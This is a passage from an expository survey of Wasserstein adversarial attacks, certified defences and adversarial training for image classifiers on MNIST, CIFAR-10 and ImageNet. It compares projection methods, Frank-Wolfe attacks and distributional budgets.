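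Levine and Feizi explain this with a k by k patch of pixels whose total brightness matters for the label, perhaps because part of a digit either occupies it or doesn't. Independent pixel noise gives the total a variance of k²σ². Flows inside the patch cancel out, so only flows across its edges change the total, and its variance is 4kσ². For a 10 by 10 patch, that is 40σ² instead of 100σ².

The radii are still very small. If a digit's pixel values add up to 100, a radius of 0.0132 is enough to move about 1.3 fully bright pixels by one place. On CIFAR-10, the best median radius was 0.000223, at an accuracy of 77.6%. For a colour image with an average value of 0.5, this equals changing one colour value of one pixel by about a third of its range and making the opposite change in the pixel next to it. The attack radius of 0.1 in the 2019 experiments is nearly 450 times as large.

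Levine and Feizi also ran the attack on their smoothed networks. On MNIST, the median radius at which it succeeded was roughly 100 times the median certified radius. The true distance to the nearest adversarial example lies between the two. Both bounds may be loose, because the certificate assumes a worst case that may never occur for a given network, and the attack wastes part of its budget. Levine and Feizi called for improvements to both the certificate and the attack.

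Smoothing did better than ordinary training on both datasets. On MNIST it also beat the model using black-and-white pixels and the ℓ∞-certified network at every radius, and adversarial training at small radii. Adversarial training did better than smoothing at larger radii on MNIST and generally on CIFAR-10. The test was slightly unfair to smoothing because it counted an abstention as an error and repeated the random vote at every iteration, which gave an image near the threshold many chances to fail.

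### Later certificates

Wegel, Assion and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness*, use the same flows without any noise. They fix a reference image R and write every other image as R + Aδ, where δ is the list of flows from R and A is a fixed matrix that applies them. If the first layer of a network computes Mx + b, then in terms of the flows it computes

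(MA)δ + (MR + b)

which is another linear layer. The result is an ordinary network that takes flows as its input, and any existing method for certifying ℓ1 balls can check it.

This avoids the problem with interval bounds because the ℓ1 ball limits the sum of all the flows. Wegel and colleagues used FROWN, a tool that bounds the network's outputs above and below by linear functions of the input. Within an ℓ1 ball, a linear function can change by at most the radius times its largest weight, so the calculation still accounts for the shared budget.

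Part of the ℓ1 ball corresponds to impossible images with negative pixel values. Excluding it can increase the certified radius, by a factor of about 1.6 in one example with a linear classifier. With this restriction and an exact certifier, the Wasserstein radius is also exact. FROWN gives only a lower bound, which depends on R. In a test with 100 MNIST images and six reference images, no reference was best overall, but taking the best result for each MNIST image raised the radii substantially.

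On a three-layer MNIST network, the certified robustness was about four times that of a smoothed classifier with similar accuracy (around 98%). Wegel and colleagues do not claim their method is better in general. FROWN scales very badly with network depth, whereas smoothing needs only the network's predictions and works at any depth.

Smoothing could be improved, since the flow construction can use other ℓ1 certificates. According to *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (2021), Yang and colleagues argued theoretically that uniform noise, not Laplace noise, is the best additive noise for ℓ1.

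Time series are a natural test for the method because they have one dimension and the flows are unique. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) nevertheless reports that smoothing improved accuracy against small attacks but gave no reasonable defence against perturbations of around 0.06.

Wegel and colleagues also used flows for attack. They ran PGD directly on the flows, projecting onto the part of the ℓ1 ball that corresponds to valid images. This projection takes much less computation than projected Sinkhorn iteration. In first experiments with at most 30 iterations for each attack, theirs was about 160 times faster than the 2019 attack, but its perturbations were about 1.2 times larger.

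## Corrected and stronger Wasserstein attacks

In 2020, Hu et al. and Wu et al. each built a much stronger attack than Wong et al.'s. Hu et al. also corrected Wong et al.'s definition of a small change.

### Dimming and clipping

Because the 2019 definition divides each image by its total brightness, two images that differ only in brightness have a Wasserstein distance of 0. Hu and colleagues dimmed the MNIST test images by dividing every pixel value by 30. Each dimmed image was at distance 0 from its original under the 2019 definition, but the network that Wong and colleagues had adversarially trained misclassified 86% of the dimmed images.

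The 2019 attack never used this loophole, because it scales each altered image back to its original brightness. The loophole does affect claims about robustness, because a network can't be robust to every image within a given distance if the definition lets all images go nearly black without increasing the distance.

Clipping pixel values to the valid range can move an adversarial image outside the Wasserstein ball. Take a row of three pixels with values (0.2, 0.9, 0.2), which add up to 1.3. Moving 0.2 from the first pixel to the second gives (0, 1.1, 0.2), at a Wasserstein distance of 0.2/1.3 ≈ 0.154. Clipping the middle value to 1 lowers the total brightness, which changes the pixels' shares of the total and raises the distance to 0.167. If the ball has radius 0.154, the clipped image is outside it.

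This rarely mattered in 2019 because the attack left much of its budget unused. When Hu and colleagues made the attack stronger but kept the clipping, the images went over budget by 50% on average and sometimes by more than 200%.

Their constrained Wasserstein ball closes both gaps. An altered image belongs to it if

- its Wasserstein distance from the original is at most ε,
- its pixel values add up to the same total as the original's, and
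- every pixel value lies between 0 and 1.

To project onto this set, Hu and colleagues add one dual variable φⱼ per pixel to projected Sinkhorn iteration. Let r be the value that a fully bright pixel has after normalisation, which is 1 divided by the image's total brightness. The projected image is then

zⱼ = wⱼ − (βⱼ + φⱼ)/λ, with φⱼ = max(0, λ(wⱼ − r) − βⱼ)

If a pixel would stay below r without φⱼ, then φⱼ is 0 and the formula is unchanged. Otherwise, φⱼ takes the value that makes zⱼ equal to r. The projection never produces a pixel brighter than r, so the attack doesn't need to clip.

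The extra constraint raised the time needed to attack the MNIST test set from 34 to 78 minutes. Hu and colleagues cut this to 38 minutes by starting each projection from the dual variables of the previous one.

### Larger steps in a better direction

Wong and colleagues used the sign of the gradient, so each step changed every pixel by the same amount before the projection. Hu and colleagues instead changed each pixel in proportion to its gradient, which is the steepest direction in ℓ2. They also took much larger steps, which could change a single pixel by up to 6% of the image's total mass. The average radius needed to fool an ordinary MNIST network fell from 0.460 to 0.135, with no increase in running time.

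They then attacked the two networks that Wong and colleagues had adversarially trained. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the column headings are the Wasserstein radius multiplied by the number of pixels.

| Network and attack | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2019 attack | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 91 | 83 | 71 |
| MNIST, larger steps | 100 | 96 | 96 | 94 | 88 | 69 | 12 | 0 |
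| MNIST, larger steps in the ℓ2 direction | 100 | 90 | 85 | 68 | 39 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, 2019 attack | 82 | 82 | 82 | 82 | 82 | 81 | 80 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10, larger steps | 81 | 80 | 78 | 70 | 55 | 23 | 1 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, larger steps in the ℓ2 direction | 76 | 68 | 58 | 35 | 20 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

The CIFAR-10 network classifies about 82% of unaltered images correctly, so the 2019 attack had almost no effect on it at radii up to 100. The full new attack reduced accuracy to 20% at a radius of 100. Larger steps account for nearly all the improvement at a radius of 500, while the new direction contributes more at 50 and below.

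### How inaccurate the old projection was

Wu and colleagues measured the error of projected Sinkhorn iteration. They drew two random 400-pixel images, at a Wasserstein distance of 0.797 from each other, and projected one onto balls around the other. For a ball of radius 0.5, the result should lie exactly 0.5 from the centre. It lay at 0.267 with a large entropy term and at 0.437 with the smallest one that didn't cause numerical errors. For a ball of radius 1.0, the image was already inside and should have stayed at 0.797, but it ended up at most 0.555 from the centre.

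The old projection thus pulls every image towards the centre of the ball, even images that need no correction. If the gradient steps are small, each projection undoes most of the progress. Wu and colleagues found that the attack barely lowered accuracy in this case. This probably explains much of the benefit that Hu and colleagues got from larger steps.

### Searching over the transport plan

Wu and colleagues removed the approximation by changing what the attack searches for. Instead of an altered image, they look for a transport plan Π and obtain the image by adding up its columns:

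maximise L(column sums of Π, y)

subject to Π ≥ 0, row i adding up to xᵢ, and Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ ≤ δ

Here x holds the original pixel values without normalisation, and δ is ε times their total. A unit of mass moved to pixel j brightens it by the same amount wherever it came from, so the gradient for every entry in column j is the loss gradient at pixel j. One ordinary backward pass through the network therefore gives the gradient for the whole table.

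After a gradient step, the table G usually breaks the constraints, and the attack has to find the closest valid plan. Only the limit on transport cost ties the rows together. Wu and colleagues replace it with a price ψ per unit of distance, which plays the same part as ψ in projected Sinkhorn iteration. For any given price, the projection works row by row:

1. Subtract ψCᵢⱼ from every entry of G.
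2. Replace row i with the closest list of non-negative numbers that adds up to xᵢ, which takes little more than a sort.
3. Compute the transport cost of the resulting plan. If it exceeds δ, the price was too low, and otherwise it was high enough.

A bisection search then finds the right price, halving the range of possible values at each trial.

The image with two pixels of mass 0.5 and a budget of 0.1 shows how this works. Suppose that the loss rises when the right pixel gets brighter and that the gradient step gives this table:

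| | To the left pixel | To the right pixel |
|---|---|---|
| From the left pixel | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| From the right pixel | −0.2 | 0.7 |

With a price of 0, the first row is already valid and the second becomes (0, 0.5). The plan moves 0.2 to the right, which is twice the budget. A price of ψ reduces the amount moved to 0.2 − ψ/2, or to 0 if that is negative. Wu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the right price, which is 1.9 here, so the search starts in the middle of that range:

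| Trial | Price ψ | Mass moved | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 0 | Too high |
| 2 | 0.475 | 0 | Too high |
| 3 | 0.238 | 0.081 | Too high |
| 4 | 0.119 | 0.141 | Too low |
| 5 | 0.178 | 0.111 | Too low |
| 6 | 0.208 | 0.096 | Too high |

The search converges on ψ = 0.2, where the plan moves exactly 0.1 and the image becomes (0.4, 0.6). With the same budget and λ = 10, projected Sinkhorn iteration reached only (0.439, 0.561).

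In the experiments, 15 trials of the new method usually gave enough precision. On CIFAR-10, projected Sinkhorn needed 79 iterations at its most accurate workable setting, and each iteration took five to seven times as long as one trial.

### Frank-Wolfe: moving towards a valid plan

Their other attack uses the Frank-Wolfe method, an optimisation algorithm from 1956 that needs no projection. At each iteration, it replaces the loss with a linear approximation and finds the valid plan that maximises this approximation. This is called the linear minimisation step because it is framed as minimising the negative of the loss. At iteration t, the attack then moves a fraction 2/(t + 1) of the way from its current plan to the new one. Any point between two valid plans is also valid, so the attack never leaves the Wasserstein ball.

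For a fixed multiplier on the transport cost, the linear problem has a simple solution: each pixel sends all its mass to the destination with the best gradient after accounting for the weighted transport cost. But two destinations can tie, and then the multiplier doesn't determine how to split the mass between them. In an example from the paper, one pixel holds all the mass, 1, and the budget allows half of it to move one place. At the right multiplier, staying and moving are equally good, so a tiny rounding error can move all the mass, which is twice what the budget allows.

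Wu and colleagues therefore add a small entropy term here too, which turns the all-or-nothing choice into a softmax:

Πᵢⱼ = xᵢ · exp((hⱼ − ψCᵢⱼ)/γ) / Σₘ exp((hₘ − ψCᵢₘ)/γ)

where hⱼ is the loss gradient at pixel j and γ, the weight of the entropy term, is 0.001. Bisection finds ψ as before. In projected Sinkhorn iteration, a small entropy term slows convergence and causes numerical errors, but it does not slow this search. The linear step takes a half to a third of the time of the exact projection, and the attack has no step size to tune.

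### How much stronger the new attacks are

Wu and colleagues attacked an ordinary network on each dataset. The table gives accuracy under attack. For the 2019 attack, it shows results with the most accurate entropy setting that worked for each dataset and radius.

| Dataset and radius | 2019 attack | Exact projection | Frank-Wolfe | Exact projection, pixel limit ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.2% | 63.4% | 67.5% | 42.6% |
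| MNIST, 0.3 | 58.2% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.001 | 89.9% | 30.3% | 33.5% | 25.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.005 | 65.6% | 3.4% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| ImageNet, 0.001 | 61.2% | 9.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, 0.005 | 38.1% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 0.0% |

At a radius of 0.005, an attack on a CIFAR-10 image with an average value of 0.5 can turn only about eight of the 3,072 colour values from black to white, using brightness from neighbouring pixels. With Wong and colleagues' entropy setting, the 2019 attack left accuracy at 85.7% at this radius, compared with 3.4% for exact projection.

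The ImageNet figures come from only 100 images, 72 of which the network classified correctly before the attack. Wu and colleagues describe their attacks as the first successful Wasserstein attacks on ImageNet.

The last column shows the effect of enforcing valid pixel values. The search over plans does not limit how much mass can arrive at one pixel. On 100 MNIST digits with a radius of 0.5, the exact-projection attack produced values as high as 4.1, and the 2019 attack produced values up to 1.5 before clipping. Wu and colleagues correct this once, at the end, with a slower projection that also limits each pixel to a value of 1. After this correction, the average distance of their adversarial examples was 0.445, compared with 0.110 for the 2019 attack at the same radius. They did not apply the correction to the 2019 attack, so the comparison favours the older method.

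A correction at the end can also make a network look more robust than it is. The search may end at an invalid image, and the correction may then restore the original label. This probably explains why accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 9% to 7% when the radius grew fivefold. The clearest example is the MNIST network that Wong and colleagues adversarially trained, where accuracy under Frank-Wolfe rose from 4.8% at a radius of 0.1 to 39.6% at 0.5. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the radius, because the larger ball contains the smaller one. Hu and colleagues avoid this problem by enforcing the pixel limit in every projection.

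### The two papers scale the radius differently

The radii of 0.005 in one paper and 100 in the other are on different scales. Wu and colleagues give the radius as a share of the whole image's mass, so 0.005 means moving 0.5% of that mass by one pixel. Hu and colleagues normalise each colour channel separately, add up the three distances and, in their tables, multiply the sum by the number of pixels.

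MNIST images have one channel and 784 pixels, so 100 on Hu and colleagues' scale is 0.128 on the other. For CIFAR-10, if the three channels are equally bright, 0.005 on the other scale first becomes 0.015. Hu and colleagues don't make clear whether they then multiply by the 1,024 pixel positions or the 3,072 colour values, so the result on their scale is either 15 or 46.

Neither group tested the other's attack, but both attacked the networks that Wong and colleagues had released. On the MNIST network, exact projection left 1.1% accuracy at a radius of 0.1, which is 78 on Hu and colleagues' scale. Hu and colleagues' attack left 39% at the larger radius of 100, so exact projection appears to be much stronger on this network. However, the two groups may have used different digits, since Hu and colleagues' MNIST results start at 100% accuracy and Wu and colleagues measured 97.3% on unaltered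 images. On CIFAR-10, exact projection left 42.2% at a radius of 0.005. If that radius is 46 on Hu and colleagues' scale, the two attacks are about equally strong, but if it is 15, exact projection is again clearly stronger.

### Training against the stronger attacks

Wu and colleagues trained new networks with the Frank-Wolfe attack and compared them with the 2019 networks at a radius of 0.5 on MNIST and 0.005 on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the lowest accuracy under the two new attacks, with valid pixel values enforced.

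| Network | No attack | 2019 attack | New attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained in 2019 | 97.3% | 86.5% | 0.6% |
| MNIST, trained with Frank-Wolfe | 95.8% | 86.8% | 59.7% |
| CIFAR-10, trained in 2019 | 81.7% | 81.0% | 41.2% |
| CIFAR-10, trained with Frank-Wolfe | 82.6% | 80.1% | 56.8% |

The old and new networks look equally robust under the 2019 attack, but the stronger attacks show a gap of about 16 points on CIFAR-10 and 59 on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 comparison somewhat favours the new network, because Wu and colleagues trained it at the same radius they tested, while Wong and colleagues had used radii from 0.01 to 0.38.

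The old MNIST network was even less robust than one with no defence. Under the attack with exact projection at a radius of 0.1, its accuracy was 1.1%, compared with 63.4% for the undefended network. Wu and colleagues suggest that the old network had overfitted to the weak attack used in its training.

Hu and colleagues also trained new networks with their attack. At a radius of 100 on their scale, these networks kept 81% accuracy on MNIST and 52% on CIFAR-10, compared with 39% and 20% for the 2019 networks. The CIFAR-10 results at larger radii are doubtful, because accuracy stayed at 43% from a radius of 200 to 1,600, which suggests that the attack was failing on this network.

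### Why the perturbations followed the shapes

Wong and colleagues noticed that their perturbations traced the outlines of objects, and they attributed this to the Wasserstein metric. Wu and colleagues argue that the entropy term was responsible, because it favours transport plans in which every pixel spreads some of its mass over its neighbours. These exchanges cancel out where neighbouring pixels are equally bright, but at an edge the bright side sends out more mass than it receives, so the image changes there.

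For example, if each pixel in a row with values (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) sends a tenth of its mass to each neighbour, the row becomes (1, 1, 0.9, 0.1, 0, 0). Only the two pixels where the 1s meet the 0s change, although the rule is the same for every pixel and doesn't use the classifier.

To test this, Wu and colleagues kept the metric fixed and varied the entropy term in the Frank-Wolfe attack. With γ = 0.001, the perturbations were sparse, changing only a few pixels, and did not follow the shapes. When they raised γ to 10, the outlines appeared. Exact projection, which has no entropy term, also gave sparse perturbations. These results are good evidence that the metric alone does not produce the outlines, though they are based on looking at example images. The metric still limits where changes can occur. A black background contains no mass to move, so with a 5 by 5 window, changes to an MNIST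 digit must stay within two pixels of its strokes.

### Shifts, rotations and blur

The original argument for the Wasserstein distance was that it treats slight shifts and distortions as small changes. If so, training against Wasserstein attacks should help a network cope with such changes. Hu and colleagues tested this with fixed amounts of translation, rotation and Gaussian blur. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with translation measured as a share of the image's width and blur by the filter's width in pixels.

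| Network | Unaltered | Shift 5% | Shift 20% | Rotate 5° | Rotate 20° | Blur 3 | Blur 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.9 | 97.8 | 48.3 | 98.5 | 91.9 | 98.6 | 62.4 |
| MNIST, Wasserstein training | 92.8 | 91.2 | 49.3 | 91.0 | 79.1 | 88.0 | 58.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 94.8 | 94.5 | 93.6 | 91.6 | 64.1 | 35.1 | 15.4 |
| CIFAR-10, Wasserstein training | 84.4 | 84.0 | 81.7 | 82.8 | 70.6 | 69.5 | 24.7 |

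Blur on CIFAR-10 was the only case where training helped at every strength, nearly doubling accuracy for the narrowest filter. Training also helped with 20-degree rotations on CIFAR-10, but not with smaller ones. In most other cases the trained network did worse, largely because it was already less accurate on unaltered images.

Hu and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the defence covers too small a radius. Shifting an MNIST digit by 5% moves it an average Wasserstein distance of 1.0, but their network's accuracy under attack had already dropped to 81% at a distance of about 0.13. If so, a stronger defence would provide the missing robustness.

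The other is that the Wasserstein ball contains too many kinds of change. In a shift, all the mass moves in the same direction, and in a blur it spreads evenly outwards, but an attacker can send neighbouring pixels' mass in unrelated directions. A network trained on such examples spends much of its effort on changes that no camera would produce. Hu and colleagues suggest restricting the attack to smooth movements, for instance by limiting the variance of the displacements:

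Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ ‖j − i‖² − ‖Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ (j − i)‖²

where i and j are pixel positions. If the whole image moves one pixel to the right, this is 1 − 1 = 0. If half the mass moves left and half moves right, it is 1 − 0 = 1. However, the constraint is not convex, so it doesn't fit into the existing projection methods. The local window is another obstacle, since a 5 by 5 window cannot represent a shift of more than two pixels.

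The two explanations could both be true, and the experiments do not distinguish between them. Hu and colleagues note that training on shifted or rotated copies already works well when someone knows which changes to expect.

### Few successors

Few researchers have since built attacks on single inputs with a Wasserstein budget. The flow-based attack by Wegel and colleagues is fast but needs larger perturbations than even the 2019 attack, so it is probably much weaker than the 2020 attacks. They say it still needs a thorough evaluation.

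*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* applies PGD to heart recordings instead of images. Because the one-dimensional Wasserstein distance has a simple formula, the attack can reduce it by gradient descent until the signal is back inside the Wasserstein ball, though not necessarily at the closest point. Clipping the signal to an ℓ∞ ball first gives the search a better starting point. The attack's best success rates on three datasets were 100%, 74% and 62%.

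Two of the paper's results suggest that its attacks were poorly optimised. The success rate sometimes fell when the budget grew, which the paper attributes to an ineffective search in the larger space. The Wasserstein attack also beat ordinary ℓ∞ PGD in most comparisons. The ℓ∞ budget was large enough to include every Wasserstein example, so a well-tuned ℓ∞ attack would have succeeded at least as often.

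Other researchers have attacked graph classifiers using a related distance that compares the structure of two graphs. More recent papers on "Wasserstein attacks", such as *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025), often limit how far an attacker can move a whole data distribution rather than a single input.

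## Wasserstein attacks on a whole data distribution

The Wasserstein attacks described so far move brightness between the pixels of one image, but another group moves probability between whole images. A test set of N images is a distribution that gives each image a probability of 1/N, and the attacker shifts this probability from the original images to altered ones. The true labels stay fixed. The size of each move is the distance between the original and altered images under an ordinary norm, usually ℓ∞ or ℓ2. The budget limits the average distance over the dataset, so an attacker can change some images a lot and leave others unchanged.

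### What an average budget allows

If image i moves a distance dᵢ, a Wasserstein budget of order p requires

( (1/N) Σᵢ dᵢᵖ )^(1/p) ≤ ε

Order 1 limits the mean distance, and order 2 limits the root mean square.

Suppose a dataset has two images, at ℓ∞ distances of 2/255 and 14/255 from their nearest decision boundaries, and ε is 8/255. If each image has its own budget of 8/255, the attacker can change only the first label. With an average budget of order 1, the attacker can change both labels by moving the first image 2/255 and the second 14/255, an average of exactly 8/255.

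Order 2 averages the squared distances. With distances in units of 1/255, the limit on that average is 64. Changing the first image adds 4/2 = 2, which leaves 62. Changing the second would add 196/2 = 98, so the attacker can move only 62/98, or 63%, of that image's probability, as if the attack altered the image 63% of the time.

| Order | What the budget limits | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mean distance | 0% |
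| 2 | Root mean square distance | 18% |
| ∞ | Largest distance | 50% |

At p = ∞, the budget limits every distance to ε. Moving one image less doesn't allow another to move further, so the problem splits into an ordinary attack on each image. For any finite p, the distributional attacker is at least as strong as one who perturbs each image separately with the same ε, because if every image moves by at most ε, the average is also at most ε.

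The best strategy is to attack the images closest to a boundary first and continue until the budget runs out, splitting the last image if necessary. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* credits Ho-Nguyen and Wright with showing that this is a fractional knapsack problem. Solving it requires only the distances that minimum-norm attacks such as DeepFool and FAB estimate. For the five distances in the first section (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1), an average budget of 0.3, with order 1, leaves 16% accuracy, compared with 60% for a budget of 0.3 per image.

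Apart from the split image, this strategy has the same effect as an ordinary attack whose budget per image is larger by an amount that depends on the model. The full curve of robust accuracy against budget therefore determines the distributional accuracy, which is another way to summarize that curve in a single number.

Researchers first used these sets of distributions for training. Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation chooses the parameters that minimise the highest expected loss over all distributions within the budget. When p = ∞, this is the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

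### A first-order attack

In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) designed what they believe is the first attack for this threat model. Earlier papers had trained networks for it but evaluated them with ordinary per-image attacks.

For a small budget, a linear approximation of the loss gives the best way to divide the budget. With order 2 and the ℓ∞ norm, each step is

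x ← x + α · sign(∇L) · ‖∇L‖₁ / Υ

where Υ is the root mean square of the gradient norms over the dataset. Images with large gradients move further, because the same distance raises their loss more. If two images have gradient norms of 1 and 3, Υ is about 2.24 and the images move by 0.45α and 1.34α. To first order, the average loss rises by 2.24α, whereas moving both images by α would raise it by 2α. A projection then scales the perturbations to bring the dataset back within the budget. At p = ∞ the gradient norm drops out of the formula, which leaves PGD.

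The choice of loss matters more here than in a per-image attack. An attack can keep raising the cross-entropy of an image that the network already misclassifies, using up budget that could have changed the prediction for another image. The DLR loss (difference of logits ratio) divides the difference between the true class's logit and the highest other logit by the difference between the highest and third-highest logits. It has the same problem, so Bai and colleagues set it to 0 for misclassified images and call the result ReDLR.

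They attacked public robust CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench and compared the results with AutoAttack, which has a fixed budget for each image. The table gives average accuracies.

| Attack | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, per image | 57.7% | 75.8% |
| Order 2, cross-entropy | 61.3% | 74.6% |
| Order 2, DLR | 79.0% | 78.7% |
| Order 2, ReDLR | 45.5% | 61.7% |

The order-2 attacks have more freedom than AutoAttack, but only the ReDLR version benefits much from it. That version also reveals differences between models that perform similarly under per-image attacks. A network by Rebuffi and colleagues and one by Gowal and colleagues had per-image accuracies of 66.6% and 66.1% at 8/255, but their order-2 accuracies were 48.0% and 59.3%.

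The same linear approximation gives a quick estimate of robustness without a full attack. Suppose the average loss is 0.5, the average loss over misclassified images is 2.0, and the budget can raise the overall average to 0.8. The network should then keep at least (2.0 − 0.8)/(2.0 − 0.5) = 80% of its original accuracy. On one architecture, the estimate took about half a second per 100 images, compared with 401 seconds for AutoAttack. However, it is a valid lower bound only for small budgets. At 8/255, it exceeded the accuracy under AutoAttack for some networks.

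### Why a higher loss need not mean more errors

Attacks maximise a surrogate such as cross-entropy because the classification error is either 0 or 1 and gives no useful gradient. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues prove that the surrogate can mislead even when an attack maximises it perfectly.

In an example with ten classes, classifier A always gives the true class a logit very slightly above nine tied rivals, so it is never wrong, but its cross-entropy is about ln 10 ≈ 2.30 everywhere. Classifier B is confident and correct on the original data, but an attacker can move 95% of the probability to inputs where one rival narrowly beats the true class and the other eight classes have negligible scores. The cross-entropy there is about ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so if the attacker can do nothing worse, B's worst average loss is about 0.66. Judged by cross-entropy, B is far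 more robust than A, although an attacker can make B wrong 95% of the time.

Le and colleagues show that such pairs exist for cross-entropy, DLR and other common losses, at every positive budget and every order, including p = ∞. A loss is certain to rank classifiers correctly only if, for each label, it has one value for all correct predictions and a single higher value for all wrong ones, and the gap between the two values is the same for every label.

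The proof uses artificial classifiers, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Among public CIFAR-10 models, the researchers found one with both higher accuracy and higher cross-entropy under attack than a ResNet-18, at all three orders they tested. They got complete reversals, with one model always wrong and the other always right, only when the whole dataset was a single hand-picked image.

In *Machine learning adversarial attacks using partial sinkhorn optimization*, Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos (2026) deal with the problem by penalising attacks that mainly raise the loss on images the model already misclassifies.

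### Collecting candidates and choosing their weights

Le and colleagues use gradients only to find altered images, and then maximise the classification error itself:

1. For each correctly classified image, choose the rival classes with the highest scores (three on CIFAR-10).
2. For each rival, take up to 16 steps of length ε/4 in the direction that raises its score fastest relative to the true class's. Stop when the label changes.
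3. Bisect the last step eight times to locate the change more precisely, and keep the closest misclassified point found for any rival.
4. Solve a linear program that decides how much of each image's probability to move, so that the misclassified share is as large as the budget allows.

The first three steps are a simple minimum-norm attack that can reach up to 4ε from the original image. With one candidate per image, the linear program is the knapsack problem. The linear program can also use candidates from other attacks. To get these candidates, the researchers ran each attack at budgets of ε and 4ε and added points found by bisecting back towards the original image.

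They tested a robust CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Its accuracy on unaltered images is 84.6%. The table gives accuracy after the linear program sets the weights.

| Source of candidates | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order ∞ | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own search | 12.9% | 25.2% | 58.5% | 4 |
| AutoAttack | 18.9% | 35.0% | 55.5% | 104 |
| Attack by Bai and colleagues | 18.4% | 31.4% | 62.3% | 5 |

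About 20 points of the drop from AutoAttack's usual 55.5% to 25.2% come from replacing the per-image budget with an average one, since AutoAttack's own candidates give 35.0% at order 2 under the average budget. The new search accounts for only the other 10 points. Under the ordinary per-image budget, it is three points weaker than AutoAttack.

A fairer comparison is with the 2023 attack in its original form, which has the same order-2 budget but moves all of each image's probability to one altered image. These are mean accuracies over all 18 models tested:

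| Dataset | 2023 attack | Its candidates, with chosen weights | New search, with chosen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 models | 45.6% | 33.6% | 29.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 4 models | 23.2% | 14.2% | 9.1% |
| ImageNet, 4 models | 35.1% | 25.1% | 17.7% |

Much of the improvement comes from using shorter perturbations. Adding the bisected points lowered mean accuracy by 3 to 20 percentage points at p = 1 and p = 2, depending on the attack and dataset, but made almost no difference at p = ∞ for most attacks. Shortening a perturbation that already fits a per-image budget gains nothing, but under an average budget the distance saved can help the attack perturb another image.

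AutoAttack keeps pixel values within the valid range, but the published algorithm for the new search has no step that does this. If the code also lacks this step, part of the new search's advantage may come from invalid images.

### Training against an average budget

*Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2025) adapts TRADES, a form of adversarial training that adds a penalty when a network's predictions differ between an original image and its perturbed version. It replaces the per-image attack in TRADES with the order-2 attack from 2023.

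Training uses small batches, but the budget covers the whole training set. Before each batch, the method estimates Υ from a random 10% of the training images. It then gives the batch a budget of δ · Υ_B/Υ, where δ is the overall budget and Υ_B is Υ computed on the batch alone. Batches with larger gradients therefore get larger budgets. The attack uses ReDLR, but the network trains on cross-entropy because ReDLR is flat on misclassified images and so provides no gradient for learning from them.

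Training from scratch would have taken too much computation, so the researchers fine-tuned five public CIFAR-10 networks for up to 20 passes through the original training data. They tested them at 8/255 with 20-step attacks:

| Original network | Unaltered images | Per-image attack | Order-2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 84.9% → 83.7% | 57.1% → 60.0% | 43.0% → 50.5% |
| Chen and Lee, 2024 | 86.5% → 85.4% | 60.1% → 62.1% | 43.8% → 53.4% |
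| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | 89.5% → 85.9% | 66.4% → 63.4% | 51.0% → 52.1% |
| Cui and colleagues, 2023 | 92.2% → 88.9% | 70.9% → 68.7% | 53.2% → 58.0% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 92.4% → 91.5% | 70.6% → 69.2% | 52.1% → 55.9% |

Order-2 accuracy rose for all five networks, but accuracy on unaltered images fell by one to four points. Per-image robustness fell for the three networks whose original training used extra data. The researchers suggest that avoiding this drop may require training from scratch against both kinds of attack.

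The gains are less certain than they look because the researchers measured them with the kind of attack used in training. The later attack by Le et al. reduced order-2 accuracy on the original networks from Cui et al. and Wang et al. to about 35%, some 17 points below the starting figures in the table. That gap is several times larger than the improvement from fine-tuning, so the fine-tuned networks need to be tested with the stronger attack.

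### An attacker's budget or a shift in the data?

Bai and colleagues describe an attacker who knows both the network and the data distribution. Some real attackers might face a budget shared across inputs. For example, a fraudster who alters thousands of transactions may care about the total cost, or a monitoring system may raise an alarm only when the average distortion is high. Such an attacker wouldn't have to see every input in advance, because knowing the distribution is enough to work out a cut-off distance and attack each input that lies closer to the boundary than that.

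For images that people look at, limiting the average change is a poor constraint, because an altered road sign is just as noticeable when the attacker leaves other signs alone. Over 1,000 images, an order-1 budget of 8/255 would let an attacker replace 31 of them completely, and a person would no longer give those images their old labels. An order-2 budget of the same size restricts large changes much more and would not quite allow one complete replacement.

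In the other reading, the set of distributions represents doubt about whether the available data match the data a model will receive in use, and no attacker is needed. This suits finance, where a market model can be wrong without anyone tampering with prices. *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025) applies the idea to networks that choose trades to offset financial risk. Its attack optimises the size and direction of the change to each price path, subject to one overall limit.

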